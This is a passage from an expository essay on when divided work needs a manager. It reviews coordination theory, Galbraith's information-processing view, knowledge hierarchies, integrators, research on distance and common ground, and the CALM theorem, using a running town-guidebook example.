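At both companies, developers finished changes sooner when congruence was higher, after the researchers allowed for the size of the change, experience and other factors. Each measure of congruence had a fairly small effect, but together they mattered more than most of the other factors. Files were also less likely to need repairs for defects found late (after release at the storage company, and during integration and system testing at the car software company). The estimated probability of such repairs was 18.6% lower at the highest observed congruence within teams than at the lowest at the storage company, and 7.6% lower at the car software company.

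These are correlations, and changes that are easy to coordinate may also be easier in other ways. Being on the same team makes it likely, but not certain, that two people talk. The chat and comment records are better evidence of whether they did, and they gave the same result.

Developers' coordination requirements kept shifting. In an average month, a developer at the storage company had about 27 of them, of which three were new. At the car software company, the figures were 26 and five. Many of the new requirements were with people in other teams. Team boundaries that a manager drew well at the start would have fit less well later, and congruence within teams did fall over time at both companies. At the storage company, only the developers who made the most changes got better at reaching the right people through chat and comments.

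The formula identifies which pairs of people need to coordinate but not how they should do it, so the results don't favour either chat or managers. It also relies on past changes to identify dependencies, so it would probably have missed the word processor's link to the operating system until somebody had fixed the first crash.

### Which mechanism wins?

In their ten-year review, Crowston and colleagues found 287 works that cited coordination theory and read 232 of them. About half just mentioned it. Only 46 made some use of the list of dependencies and mechanisms, and Malone and associates wrote 11 of those.

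Some critics objected that coordination theory isn't really a theory. The reviewers replied that theories contain concepts as well as laws, and that this one supplies useful concepts, but they admitted that its form makes it hard to test. In 1994 Malone and Crowston asked which factors would favour one mechanism over another in a given situation. Eleven years later, the reviewers wrote that "we are far from characterizing the design space" for any dependency. Most studies that applied the theory weren't explicit about what makes a mechanism better or worse, and most assumed without checking that a mechanism from one setting would work in another.

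Crowston proposes testing the theory instead by whether people who redesign work find it useful. That is a reasonable test for a catalogue, but a designer can find a list of five mechanisms useful and still pick the wrong one. Passing this test is therefore no evidence that the theory can predict which mechanism will work best.

The theory does better with broad trends, where it can borrow from economics. Malone and Crowston expected that if computers made coordination cheaper, firms would buy more from others and do less themselves. After airlines introduced computerized reservations, the share of bookings made through travel agents rose from 35% to 70%. But cheaper coordination can also lead people to coordinate more. At one company they studied, a computer conferencing system helped the company remove a layer of middle managers. Several years later, it had created almost as many jobs at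 the same grade for staff specialists, many of whom were developing new computer systems.

A piece of work needs a manager only if no other mechanism can handle the dependency with fewer drawbacks. Those drawbacks include the effort a mechanism takes, the mistakes it lets through and any new dependencies it creates, as the shared files did at the minicomputer company. The number of dependencies also matters. A points system for the photographer, a page rule and a shared map may each have fewer drawbacks than an editor, but the three together may not, since one editor can handle all three dependencies. The town can choose a mechanism only for a dependency that somebody has noticed. Nobody had noticed the word processor's dependency, so nobody could assign it to a rule, a queue or a manager.

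## The view that uncertainty and specialization create the need for managers

Rules, schedules and page limits have a weakness in common, which is that people have to set them before knowing what will happen. Jay Galbraith, an American organization theorist, started from this weakness in a 1973 book, *Designing Complex Organizations*, and a 1974 article, *Organization Design: An Information Processing View*. He argued that the less people know when they start a job, the more they have to decide while doing it, and that an organization's structure limits how many such decisions it can make.

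In this theory, task uncertainty is the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organization already has, so it depends on both the task and the organization. A town that has published ten guidebooks faces less uncertainty about the next one than a town publishing its first, even if the two books are identical.

According to Galbraith, an organization needs more information when it produces a greater variety of things, uses more kinds of specialists and resources, or sets a higher standard of performance. For example, producing a guidebook in four languages, with separate writers and mapmakers, and getting it into shops by Easter requires far more information than producing one in a single language, with no deadline and writers who draw their own maps.

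### From rules to overload

Suppose the guidebook moves online and grows to cover the whole region. Three district teams now make 100 updates a day between them, and they share one mapmaker.

The teams begin with rules. If a restaurant changes its opening hours, the writer copies the new hours from the restaurant's website. The writers don't have to ask anyone or talk to each other. But one morning the website and the sign on the door give different closing times, and no rule covers that.

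So the writer refers the exception to a manager. Galbraith saw the hierarchy as an addition to the rules, which cover routine cases and leave the manager free to handle exceptions. When an exception affects two teams, the manager they share is the nearest person who can see both sides of it.

As exceptions multiply, the organization sets targets. A team may reroute its own walks, provided each walk still takes under two hours and starts at a bus stop. Other teams can rely on the time limit and the bus stop without knowing the route. The team consults the manager only when a walk can't meet these targets.

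Suppose the manager can settle ten exceptions a day. If 5% of the updates still produce an exception, five arrive on an average day, and the manager has half the day free. If the exceptions arise independently, more than ten will arrive on only about one day in 90.

When the exception rate quadruples to 20%, twenty exceptions arrive each day and the manager, who had been half idle, can settle only ten. After a five-day week, 50 decisions are waiting, and the next writer to ask will wait five working days for an answer. Some writers will stop work until they hear. Others will guess, and if two of them guess differently about the same bridge, they create a new exception.

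A second manager would raise the limit to 20, just enough for an average day. But some exceptions would then involve both managers' staff, and a third person would have to settle those. Galbraith expected the overload to move up the hierarchy in this way until the organization either reduced the number of decisions it had to make or increased its capacity to make them.

### Four remedies

Galbraith offered two ways to do each. Suppose eight of the 20 daily exceptions arise because an update reaches the mapmaker late, eight are clashes between teams over the mapmaker's time or the shared map, and four are problems nobody had foreseen.

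**Slack resources** are spare time, money, stock or staff. If the town promises to update the map within three days instead of one, a late update no longer matters and eight exceptions disappear, but visitors get an older map.

**Self-contained tasks** give each group everything it needs to produce its own output. If each district has its own mapmaker and map, the teams have nothing to clash over, which eliminates a different eight exceptions. But the town now pays three mapmakers, who may not all be busy, and it may lose the one who was especially good at old street plans.

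**Vertical information systems** help the manager instead. An assistant sorts the questions, and a screen shows the state of every walk. If this lets the manager settle 20 questions a day, the writers can keep referring every question.

**Lateral relations** let people settle an exception at their own level. The teams and the mapmaker sort out the eight clashes by phone, and only the other twelve go up the hierarchy. Galbraith listed the lateral forms in order of increasing effort, from direct contact through liaison roles, task forces and standing teams to integrators, whose main job is to reconcile the work of different specialists. Managers with some formal power over the departments they link come next, followed by matrix organizations, in which an employee has two bosses.

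| Remedy | Exceptions that arise | Exceptions that reach the manager | Exceptions the manager can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Slack resources | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Self-contained tasks | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| Vertical information systems | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lateral relations | 20 | 12 | 10 |

With these numbers, only the information system is enough by itself, and it leaves no margin. Combining slack with either self-contained tasks or lateral relations reduces the manager's load to four.

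The remedies have different effects on the need for managers. Slack and self-contained tasks reduce it, because fewer decisions affect more than one team. An information system makes a central manager more useful, and it may lead an organization to centralize decisions it would otherwise have delegated. The early forms of lateral relations take work away from managers, but the later forms add managers, and a matrix has more of them than the hierarchy it replaced.

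Making tasks self-contained is close to not dividing the work. The town still divides the region into districts, but it no longer separates writing from mapmaking within each one. Slack is harder to place among the usual responses to interdependent work, because nobody coordinates when the spare time keeps one team's delay from affecting the next team.

Galbraith thought the four remedies covered all the possibilities, and that an organization that chose none of them would get slack anyway. If 20 exceptions arrive for every ten the manager settles, updates will be late whatever the town has promised. This makes the theory hard to refute, because an overloaded organization that does nothing counts as having chosen slack, the first remedy. Evidence that a project runs without a manager can also mislead, because the project may be coping by running late.

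### Passing up only the hard problems

Galbraith didn't explain why the person who settles exceptions should be a superior, or how much the people below should know. The economist Luis Garicano proposed an answer in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). In his model, workers run into problems during production, and learning to solve a problem is costly. A worker who can't solve one can ask someone else, but this takes up that person's time even if they don't know the answer either.

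In a simple version, each worker meets one problem a day. Workers can solve a share *F* of the problems themselves, and each question takes up a fraction *h* of a manager's day. The number of workers one manager can support is then

n = 1 / (h × (1 − F))

If a question takes a manager a tenth of a day to answer and workers can solve 80% of their problems themselves, the manager can support 50 workers. If they can solve 95%, the manager can support 200. Similarly, the guidebook's manager, who settles ten exceptions a day, can handle 50 updates a day if 20% are exceptions, or 200 if 5% are.

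The arrangement can be worthwhile because only one person has to learn the rare solutions. Suppose 51 people each face one problem a day, and each solved problem is worth 1. If everybody has basic training and nobody asks for help, they solve 80% of the problems and produce 40.8 a day. If one of them instead stops producing, learns to solve 99% of all problems, and answers the other 50 people's questions, the group produces 49.5, minus the cost of training one expert. If all 51 learned to solve 99%, they would produce 50.49, minus the cost of training 51 experts. The hierarchy is better than training everyone if the extra knowledge costs more than about 2% of a worker's daily output per person per day.

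The model's firm is therefore a pyramid. Production workers learn to solve the common problems, a smaller group learns the less common ones, and those at the top handle the rarest. If questions become easier to ask, for example through better telephones, workers should learn less and ask more. A good database would instead make knowledge easier to get, so they should ask less and decide more for themselves. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) found this pattern among American and European manufacturers. Production workers had more autonomy where they had computer-aided design and manufacturing tools, and less where an internal network made communication easier.

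In *Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge*, Garicano and Thomas Hubbard looked for such pyramids in law firms, where associates work under partners. They used records of thousands of American law offices from the 1992 Census of Services. In larger markets, where lawyers specialized more by field, a larger share of them worked in hierarchies and each partner had more associates. This fits the model, since an expert in a narrow field needs many clients, and many associates to handle the routine parts of their cases.

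Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimated that hierarchy raised American lawyers' output by at least 30%, compared with offices in which lawyers didn't divide work by difficulty. The figure depends on their model being roughly right, because nobody observed the same offices without their hierarchies. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of this research, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call the empirical literature "nascent" but report that it has so far confirmed many of the main predictions.

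Unlike in Galbraith's hierarchies, each worker's problem in Garicano's model is unrelated to the others'. The expert at the top knows more about hard problems but needn't see all the parts or have authority to change them. That person isn't a manager by the definition used so far. The law firms show that people gain from sending hard questions to somebody who knows the answers. This is a reason to have experts on call, even when the work is pooled, but it doesn't show that coupled work needs somebody in charge.

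Garicano's model also depends on workers not knowing who has the answer. If the guidebook's writers could tell that a question was about copyright, they would skip the manager and ask the copyright lawyer. The hierarchy exists because a worker who can't solve a problem often can't tell what kind of problem it is either.

### Specialists who want different things

In both theories, the difficulty is that an answer is missing. Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch of Harvard Business School were more interested in colleagues who have different answers. Their work helped found contingency theory. As the podcast Talking About Organizations explains, this is the view that the best way to structure an organization depends on local and outside conditions, so no single way is best for all.

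Lawrence and Lorsch (1967), in *Organization and environment*, compared ten American companies, of which six made plastics, two made packaged foods and two made containers. The plastics firms depended on new products, and their researchers often couldn't tell in advance whether an idea would work. The container firms sold much the same product every year and competed on quality and prompt delivery. The food firms were in between.

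The authors used two main concepts. Differentiation is how much departments differ in the way they are organized and in how their managers think and work. Integration is how well departments that have to work together do so. Differentiation therefore means more than division of labour. Sixty people writing listings have divided the labour, but they aren't differentiated, because they all see the job the same way.

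Lawrence and Lorsch sent questionnaires to managers in each company and interviewed them. They measured differentiation on four dimensions:

- how formal a department's structure was, for example how many levels it had and how often superiors reviewed people's work;
- whether its managers cared most about costs, customers or science;
- how far ahead they thought;
- whether they paid more attention to the task or to getting on with colleagues.

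A sales manager may want an answer by Friday, while a research chemist expects a result in three years. Their attitudes suit their jobs but make them exasperating to each other.

To measure integration, they asked managers to rate the relations between each pair of departments on a seven-point scale, from full unity of effort to relations that could hardly be worse. They used a third set of questions to measure the uncertainty of the market, science and production methods that the departments dealt with. These questions covered how clear the information was, how sure managers were about causes and effects, and how long they had to wait to learn whether a decision had worked. They measured performance by changes in profits and sales and by the share of a firm's sales that came from new products.

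In the comparison across industries, the strong plastics firm scored 10.7 for differentiation (how unlike its departments were), the strong food firm 8.0 and the strong container firm 5.7. Their scores for integration (how well the departments worked together) were almost the same, at 5.6, 5.3 and 5.7.

In plastics and food, the weak firms were less differentiated and less integrated than their successful rivals. In containers, the two firms were equally differentiated, but the weaker one was less integrated.

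Differentiation and integration work against each other, because people who think differently find it harder to agree. A firm could reach agreement with less effort if its chemists thought like salespeople, but it would probably invent less. The strong plastics firms kept these differences and put a lot of effort into reconciling them.

### The integrator

The strong container firm coordinated its departments through paperwork, direct contact between managers and an ordinary hierarchy. The strong food firm also had temporary teams drawn from several departments, and individual managers whose main job was to integrate the departments' work. The strong plastics firm had a department for integration, along with permanent teams at three levels of management. About 22% of its managers held integrating jobs, compared with 17% in the food firm and none in the container firm.

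The hierarchy was enough in the container industry because senior managers could get the information they needed. The main problem was fitting production to delivery dates. A senior manager could see orders, stocks and machine capacity in a report, and could therefore make a sensible decision when sales and production disagreed. In plastics, the relevant facts might be in a chemist's notebook or in a conversation with one customer, so a senior manager who overruled the chemist would often know less than the chemist did.

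In the strong firms, integrators had influence mainly because colleagues thought they were knowledgeable. In the weaker firms, colleagues were more likely to mention the integrator's formal position or closeness to senior management. Good integrators also had an outlook midway between those of the departments. They could take a salesperson's end-of-week deadline and a chemist's three-year project equally seriously, and they expected to be rewarded for the success of the whole product.

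Lawrence and Lorsch also studied how people handled disagreements, partly by asking managers how well old proverbs described their firm. "Might overcomes right", for instance, suggests a firm where the stronger party forces a decision. The successful firms relied more on confrontation, which here meant working on the disagreement openly until the parties had a solution, rather than forcing a result or smoothing things over.

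An integrator of this kind is only partly a manager, because they can see across the parts but often have no authority to revise anyone's work. For the guidebook, the integrator could be someone who understands both maps and prose and spends the week going between the mapmaker and the writers, with no power to overrule either. Others have since adopted the role in online crowd work and in teams of AI coding agents.

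Daft and Lengel (1986) explain why such a person may succeed where an information system fails. They distinguish uncertainty, where people know the question but lack the answer, from equivocality, where people have several conflicting interpretations and may not agree on the question. The number of people who walk to the lighthouse each day is uncertain, but somebody can count them. However, the walk writer may think the route is for scenery, while the tourism office thinks it is for bringing visitors past the shops. The count won't settle that disagreement, and each side will probably find support in it.

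Daft and Lengel rank coordination mechanisms by whether they suit uncertainty or equivocality. Rules, formal information systems and reports suit uncertainty. Direct contact, integrators and group meetings suit equivocality, because people can interrupt, ask what somebody means and change their minds. In their account, interdependence between departments produces uncertainty, and differentiation produces equivocality. Galbraith's exceptions mostly involve uncertainty, while the plastics firms' quarrels often involved equivocality.

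### Ten firms and a questionnaire

The evidence for the integrator is weaker than the idea's fame suggests. The study covered only ten companies, with one strong firm and one weak firm in each of the food and container industries. Any other difference between the two container firms, such as a better factory or a luckier choice of customers, could explain why one did better.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Managers at a profitable company may rate relations between departments highly because there is money for everybody's projects. The same managers rated both integration and uncertainty, so their general opinion of the company could have affected both ratings.

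Later researchers concentrated on the uncertainty questions. In 1973, Henry Tosi, Ramon Aldag and Ronald Storey compared managers' answers with objective measures of how volatile their industries were, and found no significant correlations. In 1982, Neil Snyder and William Glueck asked industry analysts instead of managers, and found that the analysts' judgments correlated with measured volatility. Sund (2008), in *Perceived trends and uncertainty in the hotel industry*, lists further criticisms from 1975 and 1994, and adds that researchers have measured environmental uncertainty in such different ways that their results are hard to compare.

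The 1973 result is stronger evidence against the scale than against the theory. A manager who doesn't notice that the market is changing won't refer any exceptions, however volatile the industry. Perceived uncertainty may therefore predict how much people coordinate, while actual uncertainty predicts how much they should have coordinated. Because the theory is about what makes firms succeed, testing it also requires a measure of actual uncertainty, which the questionnaire may not have captured.

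Galbraith's own definition is even harder to measure, since nobody has a unit for the information a task requires. Van de Ven and Delbecq came fairly close to measuring it with their measures of difficulty and variability at the employment-security agency.

### Coupled or merely unpredictable

Thompson looked at how much the parts of a job affect each other, and Galbraith at how much of the job people can foresee. These two factors often go together, which is one reason the theories are hard to tell apart in practice. When they don't, the theories lead to different advice.

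Suppose the harbour walk includes a ferry that stops running every November. The walk then needs another way across, the map needs redrawing and the old-town walk has to start from a different bus stop. These parts are tightly coupled, so Thompson's rule calls for mutual adjustment. But everyone knows the date, so the town can work out a winter plan once and reuse it every year without further adjustment.

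Suppose a health inspector closes one of the restaurants the day before the book goes to print, and the owner threatens to sue if the listing mentions the closure. No template covers this, so somebody has to decide by the evening whether to mention it. The decision is needed even though the other 59 listings aren't affected and the work is pooled by Thompson's classification, which implies that a template should be enough.

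The person who decides need not be a manager. The writer of the listing could decide, and probably knows more about the restaurant than anyone else. The town has reason to send the question to a manager if the writer lacks the legal knowledge, if the town would have to pay the damages, or if it wants to treat the next closed restaurant the same way. The first is Garicano's reason. The second concerns responsibility, and the third concerns consistency, which makes the listings slightly interdependent. Uncertainty doesn't create a need for a manager when an exception affects nobody else and the worker knows enough to settle it.

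Galbraith's argument for referring exceptions upward is strongest when work is both uncertain and coupled, because a decision made in one place can then cause trouble in another. In that sense, it adds to Thompson's theory more than it competes with it. Castañer and Ketokivi (2018) combine the two in *Toward a Theory of Organizational Integration*, starting from Thompson's three types of interdependence and then asking which set of integrating devices is likely to work in a given task environment.

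More uncertainty doesn't always mean more management, either. When the online guidebook has no exceptions, a manager has nothing to settle. At an exception rate of 5%, one manager copes easily, but at 20% the same manager becomes the bottleneck. Van De Ven and colleagues found something like this in their 1976 study, which measured uncertainty as well as work flow. Where tasks were more uncertain, people relied less on rules and superiors, and more on meetings and talking directly.

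## The view that shared knowledge decides

On the fourth account of coordination, the most important factor is how much workers already know about the job and each other. This knowledge makes talking directly quicker. Two route writers who both know the river can decide what to do about the closed footbridge in one short call, but if one has never been to the town, the other must first describe the banks, the lanes and the next bridge.

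Gary and Judith Olson (2000), in *Distance Matters*, reviewed more than ten years of research on teams that worked in one room or far apart. They explained much of what they saw by common ground, the knowledge that collaborators share and know they share. An American in London who asks a fellow American the way to London Bridge will probably get directions to Tower Bridge, which is more famous. A German tourist who asks the same question in Arizona will get directions to Lake Havasu, where the real London Bridge now stands.

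The Olsons also distinguished two kinds of work. Tightly coupled work depends on several people's skills and is ambiguous or unusual, so people need frequent, complicated conversations with quick replies. Loosely coupled work has fewer dependencies or is more routine. For example, someone must approve a travel voucher before it can be paid, but people don't need to discuss what approval means.

### What distance does to coupled work

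At one company, the Olsons observed six software teams that each shared a single room. These teams produced twice as much software per hour of staff time as the company average and delivered it in a third of the usual time. They had also learned a new development method and had no other projects, so the rooms may explain only part of the gain. But the rooms did help, because people overheard conversations they needed to join, noticed when somebody had been stuck for a while, and could refer to something on a flip chart by pointing at it.

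In the laboratory, more than 70 groups of three people who already knew one another had an hour and a half to design an automatic post office. Groups that worked remotely with a shared editor and a sound link produced worse designs than groups in one room. Adding good video closed the gap in quality, but the remote groups still spent more time clarifying what they meant and organizing their work. In another experiment, pairs from different countries, speaking English as a second language, had to reconcile two slightly different maps. They did significantly better with video than with sound alone, partly because they could use gestures and see when the other person was confused.

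Companies often responded by reorganizing the work so that distant sites no longer shared the tightly coupled parts, much as the town could give the routes and the map to one writer. One software group split its design into loosely coupled modules and gave each module to a single site. Staff who reconciled financial figures switched from reporting by product line, which required working closely with distant colleagues, to reporting by region. Neither change required a new manager to coordinate the sites.

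The most interesting exception was a telecommunications company where over 1,000 software engineers at four main sites maintained millions of lines of code. The program's structure had stayed much the same for more than a decade. Everyone knew who owned which part, who could change it and what sort of change caused trouble. New engineers needed about two years to learn this.

The Olsons called this work moderately to loosely coupled because it was no longer ambiguous to the people doing it. Work on the same code would presumably be tightly coupled for a thousand newcomers. If common ground makes work count as loosely coupled, it's partly true by definition that loosely coupled work succeeds at a distance. The Olsons offered their ideas as hypotheses that others still had to test. The case suggests that shared knowledge can replace a lot of conversation, but the company also had a detailed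 formal process, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

### After the tools improved

Fifteen years later, *New Fundamentals for CSCW Research*, an article about computer-supported cooperative work, called collaboration across distance "the new normal" in engineering, research and software development. The Olsons had expected better technology to solve only some of the problems. Their 2010 paper with three colleagues was titled "Shared identity helps partially distributed teams, but distance still matters".

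*A "Distance Matters" Paradox* (2022) describes ten months of observation in a remote organization whose teams collaborated very well internally but struggled to work with each other. The paper argues that helping people collaborate within a team can harm collaboration between teams. The guidebook's three district teams could have the same problem. If the harbour team develops its own abbreviations and chat channel, its members may understand each other faster but become harder for everyone else to understand.

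Srikanth and Puranam (2011), in *Integrating distributed work*, used survey data on 126 business processes that firms had moved abroad to examine whether common ground is more than a by-product of talking a lot. If it were only that, a company could just buy better video equipment. Performance could suffer when these processes were interdependent with work at home. Building common ground helped, and the researchers could distinguish its effect from the effects of opening communication channels and making the processes more modular. They suggested that firms may be investing too little in common ground.

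The same researchers later interviewed 32 managers about 60 offshore software projects. *The Firm as a Coordination System* (2014) reports that projects spread across sites within one firm relied on tacit coordination, in which people use common ground to fit their work together without discussing every step. Shared history and a common authority may explain this. A hierarchy could therefore help workers coordinate even when no manager is making decisions, because it has given them the same training and habits.

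### Four problems and a fifth

Puranam and colleagues place this in a broader account of four problems that every organization has to solve. An organization has to split its goal into tasks (task division), match the tasks to people (task allocation), give people a reason to do their tasks (reward provision), and give them the information to fit their tasks to everyone else's (information provision).

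They argue that a group counts as an organization if and only if it has some solution, even a bad one, to each of the four. Puranam and Clement (2020), in *The Organizational Analytics E-Book*, add exception management, because no set of solutions is likely to be perfect or permanent.

A manager can solve any of these problems without solving the rest. The Olsons describe a consultancy that installed software for sharing knowledge but rewarded consultants for outdoing each other. The software addressed information provision, but the consultants had no incentive to share their best ideas. This was a failure of cooperation rather than coordination, so an editor with a better view of the work wouldn't have fixed it.

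Puranam and colleagues take their standard for information provision from the economist Thomas Schelling. People need enough information "to act as though accurately anticipating each other's actions", but they don't have to actually anticipate them. For example, a designer who follows the schedule may know nothing about the editor but still opens the file on the day it arrives.

### When one worker must predict another

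In *Organization design* (2012), Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen distinguish interdependence between tasks from interdependence between the people who do them. Epistemic interdependence exists when one worker must predict another's actions to choose well. Predictive knowledge is the knowledge that makes such predictions possible.

Suppose Ana is writing the harbour walk while Carla draws the map. Ana can include the lighthouse or leave it out. Carla can draw a small-scale map that reaches the lighthouse or a large-scale one that shows the streets better. They work at the same time, in different places, and a mismatch means three hours of redrawing. The tasks are interdependent because the right map makes the walk more valuable. Carla also has to predict whether Ana will include the lighthouse.

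If Carla has no idea what Ana will do, she guesses wrong half the time and loses an average of 90 minutes per guess, so a ten-minute phone call is worth making. But if she has worked with Ana for years and guesses right 95% of the time, she loses only nine minutes on average, and the call is no longer worth it.

Tasks can be interdependent without creating this need for prediction. Suppose instead that Ana finishes the walk on Monday, and Carla starts the map on Tuesday. The walk and the map affect each other's value as much as before, but Carla can now read where the walk goes rather than predict it. If the town pays Ana for the walk alone, Ana doesn't need to predict what Carla will do either.

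Task interdependence isn't necessary for people's choices to depend on each other, either. Suppose Ana and Carla write restaurant listings, and a listing for the bakery is equally useful whether or not anyone writes about the fish restaurant. The town then offers a prize to whoever writes more listings by Friday. Ana should write five if Carla is going to write four, but she may as well stop early if Carla is going to write 20. The tasks are still independent, but the prize has made the writers' choices depend on each other.

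The map example also shows why common ground requires more than accurate knowledge. Carla may know that Ana always includes a lighthouse if there is one. But if Ana doesn't realize that Carla knows this, Ana may leave the lighthouse out to suit the large-scale map that Carla usually draws. Carla, meanwhile, draws a small-scale map to suit Ana, so the walk and the map don't match even though each has correctly remembered the other's habit.

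### Knowing how the parts fit

If five walk writers and a mapmaker each had to anticipate the other five, they would need to make 30 predictions. Someone who knows how the parts fit together can make most of these predictions unnecessary. Puranam and colleagues call this architectural knowledge, which they define, following Carliss Baldwin, as "knowledge about the components of a complex system and how they are related". An editor with this knowledge can set the map's scale and edges, give every walk eight pages, and require each one to start at a particular bus stop. The writers can then follow their instructions without knowing why the map's edges are where they are.

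This is a strong argument for having one person who understands the whole book, but a weaker one for keeping that person in charge throughout. If the editor wrote the instructions and then left, the writers would still coordinate until something happened that the instructions didn't cover.

People mostly gain architectural knowledge from experience, so it is more likely to exist for familiar goals. For a new kind of project, there may be nobody who has it.

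The telecommunications company took the opposite approach from the single editor and taught the structure to almost everyone. Each engineer spent two years learning it, but an engineer who knows what a change will break can deal with it without asking. If the structure had changed every year, most of what the engineers learned would have been out of date before they finished.

### How people divide a toy

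Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien (2015), in *Object Salience in the Division of Labor*, studied how people divide work when nobody starts with architectural knowledge. A group making a chair could divide the work by object, giving one person the legs, another the seat and another the back, or by activity, having one person cut all the wood, another sand it and another varnish it. Raveendran and colleagues expected people to prefer dividing by object, because objects are easier to picture and talk about, even when people had no reason to think it was more efficient.

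The researchers recruited 80 students. Sixteen groups of four planned and built two models from Meccano, a construction toy with metal parts that screw together. One model divided easily into separate sections and the other didn't, but both took about 20 steps and almost the same number of pieces. Groups had five minutes to plan each model and 45 minutes to build it. Half the groups started with one model and half with the other. Another 16 students worked alone and only made plans, deciding how many imaginary recruits to hire and what each should do. The researchers counted how many separate jobs each plan defined by object, such as the battery section, and how many by activity, such as picking out the pieces.

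| Average number of jobs in a plan | By object | By activity |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, easily separated model | 4.31 | 0.13 |
| Groups, hard-to-separate model | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| Individuals, easily separated model | 4.13 | 0.38 |
| Individuals, hard-to-separate model | 1.69 | 1.19 |

People did prefer to divide the work by object. The difference between groups and individuals came from the model that was hard to separate, where groups defined almost twice as many jobs by object as individuals did. One explanation is that people who have to agree on a division choose one they expect the others to see too. Groups also stuck to familiar partners, and every group began planning its second model by trying to keep the subgroups from the first.

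The preference may have made them less effective. On the hard-to-separate model, 12 groups included some jobs defined by activity and had an average of 4.67 steps left when time ran out, while the four groups that divided the work only by object had eight. Four groups is a small sample, and because the groups chose their own plans, the better planners may also have been better builders. In a separate test, individuals who read a one-line description of each activity before seeing the models focused on activities for both models, which suggests that the original preference came from what was easy to notice rather than from what was efficient.

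Strangers can therefore agree on a division in five minutes without a manager, but the division everyone sees may not be the best one. The people planning alone were the closest thing to managers in the experiment, and they relied less on objects for the difficult model. But nobody built anything from their plans, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a manager would have done better.

Once people have divided the work, they still have to decide who does what. In *Division of Labor Through Self-Selection*, Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien used a computer model to compare workers who pick the tasks they are best at with managers who fill each vacancy with the best person available. Workers who choose for themselves may crowd into some tasks and leave others empty, because they don't consider who else might be suited to each task. Managers may give a task to the best candidate available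 when a better one will arrive later. In the model, self-selection did better only when workers were highly skilled at a few tasks each, nobody could foresee when they would be available, and the tasks had little effect on one another. The model didn't account for the possibility that workers might be more motivated by work they choose, or might know their own skills better than managers do.

### Coordinating by prediction

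On this account, reciprocal work can run without a manager if the workers can predict each other well enough, and pooled work can fail if they can't. Neither expectation follows from Thompson's types alone, because they describe the work but not what the workers know.

Suppose the town asks two writers to cover 30 of the 60 restaurants each but doesn't say which. If they choose at random without talking, on average 15 restaurants will get two listings and another 15 will get none. If each knows that one of them always starts from A and the other from Z, they will cover all 60. Thompson could fairly reply that dividing the alphabet is a form of standardization, the mechanism he recommended for pooled work. But on the knowledge account, the rule works because it makes each writer predictable to the other, and a habit that both know about would do just as well.

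Suppose five writers and a mapmaker have made ten guidebooks together. When Ana mentions a lighthouse, the old-town writer expects the map's scale to shrink and starts describing turnings by their shops, because the street names will be hard to read. The harbour writer from the next district moves a bus stop without being asked. The walks and the map still depend on each other as much as before, but an editor has little to settle.

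Now suppose the town keeps all its files and templates and hires six new people. Galbraith might say that the organization still has most of the information it had before. The new writers can look up how previous books handled lighthouses, but they don't know whether the others have read the same file, or what each of them will do about it. They need more calls, firmer instructions or an editor, even though the book is the same. (Strangers can sometimes predict each other from their roles, and copies of one AI model might do so because they are alike.)

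The research on remote work and offshoring makes this plausible, but it doesn't compare teams with and without managers on the same coupled task. Prediction also depends on the future resembling the past. The experienced writers know what Ana does with lighthouses because she has done it before. If the town decides halfway through that the book must also work for wheelchair users, every route may have to change, and the others won't be able to predict which paths Ana will drop, even after ten years of knowing her habits.

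## Which dependencies make coordination unavoidable

The four accounts explain how much coordination divided work needs and which kind suits it, but they give no exact test for whether it needs any. Computer scientists have such a test for networks of machines. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) applies it to organizations and argues that it largely matches Thompson's three types.

### Conclusions that new information can't undo

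Suppose the guidebook's listing writers also collect opening hours. A writer who finds a bakery open on Sunday can immediately tell the editor that visitors can get breakfast on Sundays, because nothing the other writers find will make that false. A writer who wants to say that nothing opens on Sunday has to hear from all the others and know that they have finished looking.

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes the same contrast between two standard computing tasks. A deadlock is a circle of programs, each waiting for the next. A machine that finds one can report it at once, since more information can only reveal more deadlocks. A garbage collector frees memory that no program still refers to. A machine can't be sure that a piece of memory is unused until it has heard from every other machine, because any of them might hold a reference to it.

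Finding deadlocks is a monotonic task, in which new information can add to earlier conclusions but never invalidate them. If P(S) is what a program concludes from the information S, the program is monotonic when

S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T)

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") states that a program can run correctly without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new input never makes it retract earlier output. Running correctly here means reaching the same outcome whatever order messages arrive in. Coordination slows programs down because it makes machines wait. According to Hellerstein and Alvaro, some of the best data stores can spend 90% of their time waiting for coordination, and a store built to avoid it ran more than 100 times faster.

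Joseph Hellerstein conjectured the theorem in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues proved it for networks of machines running database queries. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extended it to a much wider range of systems. In an example from that paper, the same votes may or may not require coordination, depending on what counts as an answer. Three people are voting, and the first two have chosen different candidates. An official can safely announce "no majority yet", because the final result, whatever it is, will add to that announcement without contradicting it. But if "no majority" has to be a final result, the official must close the polls before announcing it.

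In this section, "coordination" means delaying someone's work so that it won't conflict with someone else's. The term is narrower here than in Malone and Crowston's theory, and it excludes sending people the information they need or giving everyone a template before they start. "Coordination-free" work may therefore still have a template and a schedule.

### What happens to Thompson's types

Ju reaches a different result for each type.

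**Pooled work is monotonic.** When the bakery listing arrives, the book gains a listing and the one for the fish restaurant is still right.

**Sequential work is monotonic if everyone follows the order.** Suppose the harbour writer sends in the walk one stretch at a time, a translator translates each stretch into French, and the designer lays out the French. Each new stretch adds text without changing the pages already laid out. The designer waits for the translation only because there is nothing to lay out until it arrives.

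**Reciprocal work may or may not be monotonic**, depending on whether feedback adds to earlier output or retracts it. Suppose two writers are building a web page of local stories with no length limit. One describes a shipwreck, the other adds the museum that has the ship's bell, and the first then adds the beach where the bell washed up. Each reacts to the other, but neither has to retract anything, so the work is monotonic. The lighthouse detour isn't monotonic, because the smaller map makes some of the old-town directions useless and somebody has to rewrite them.

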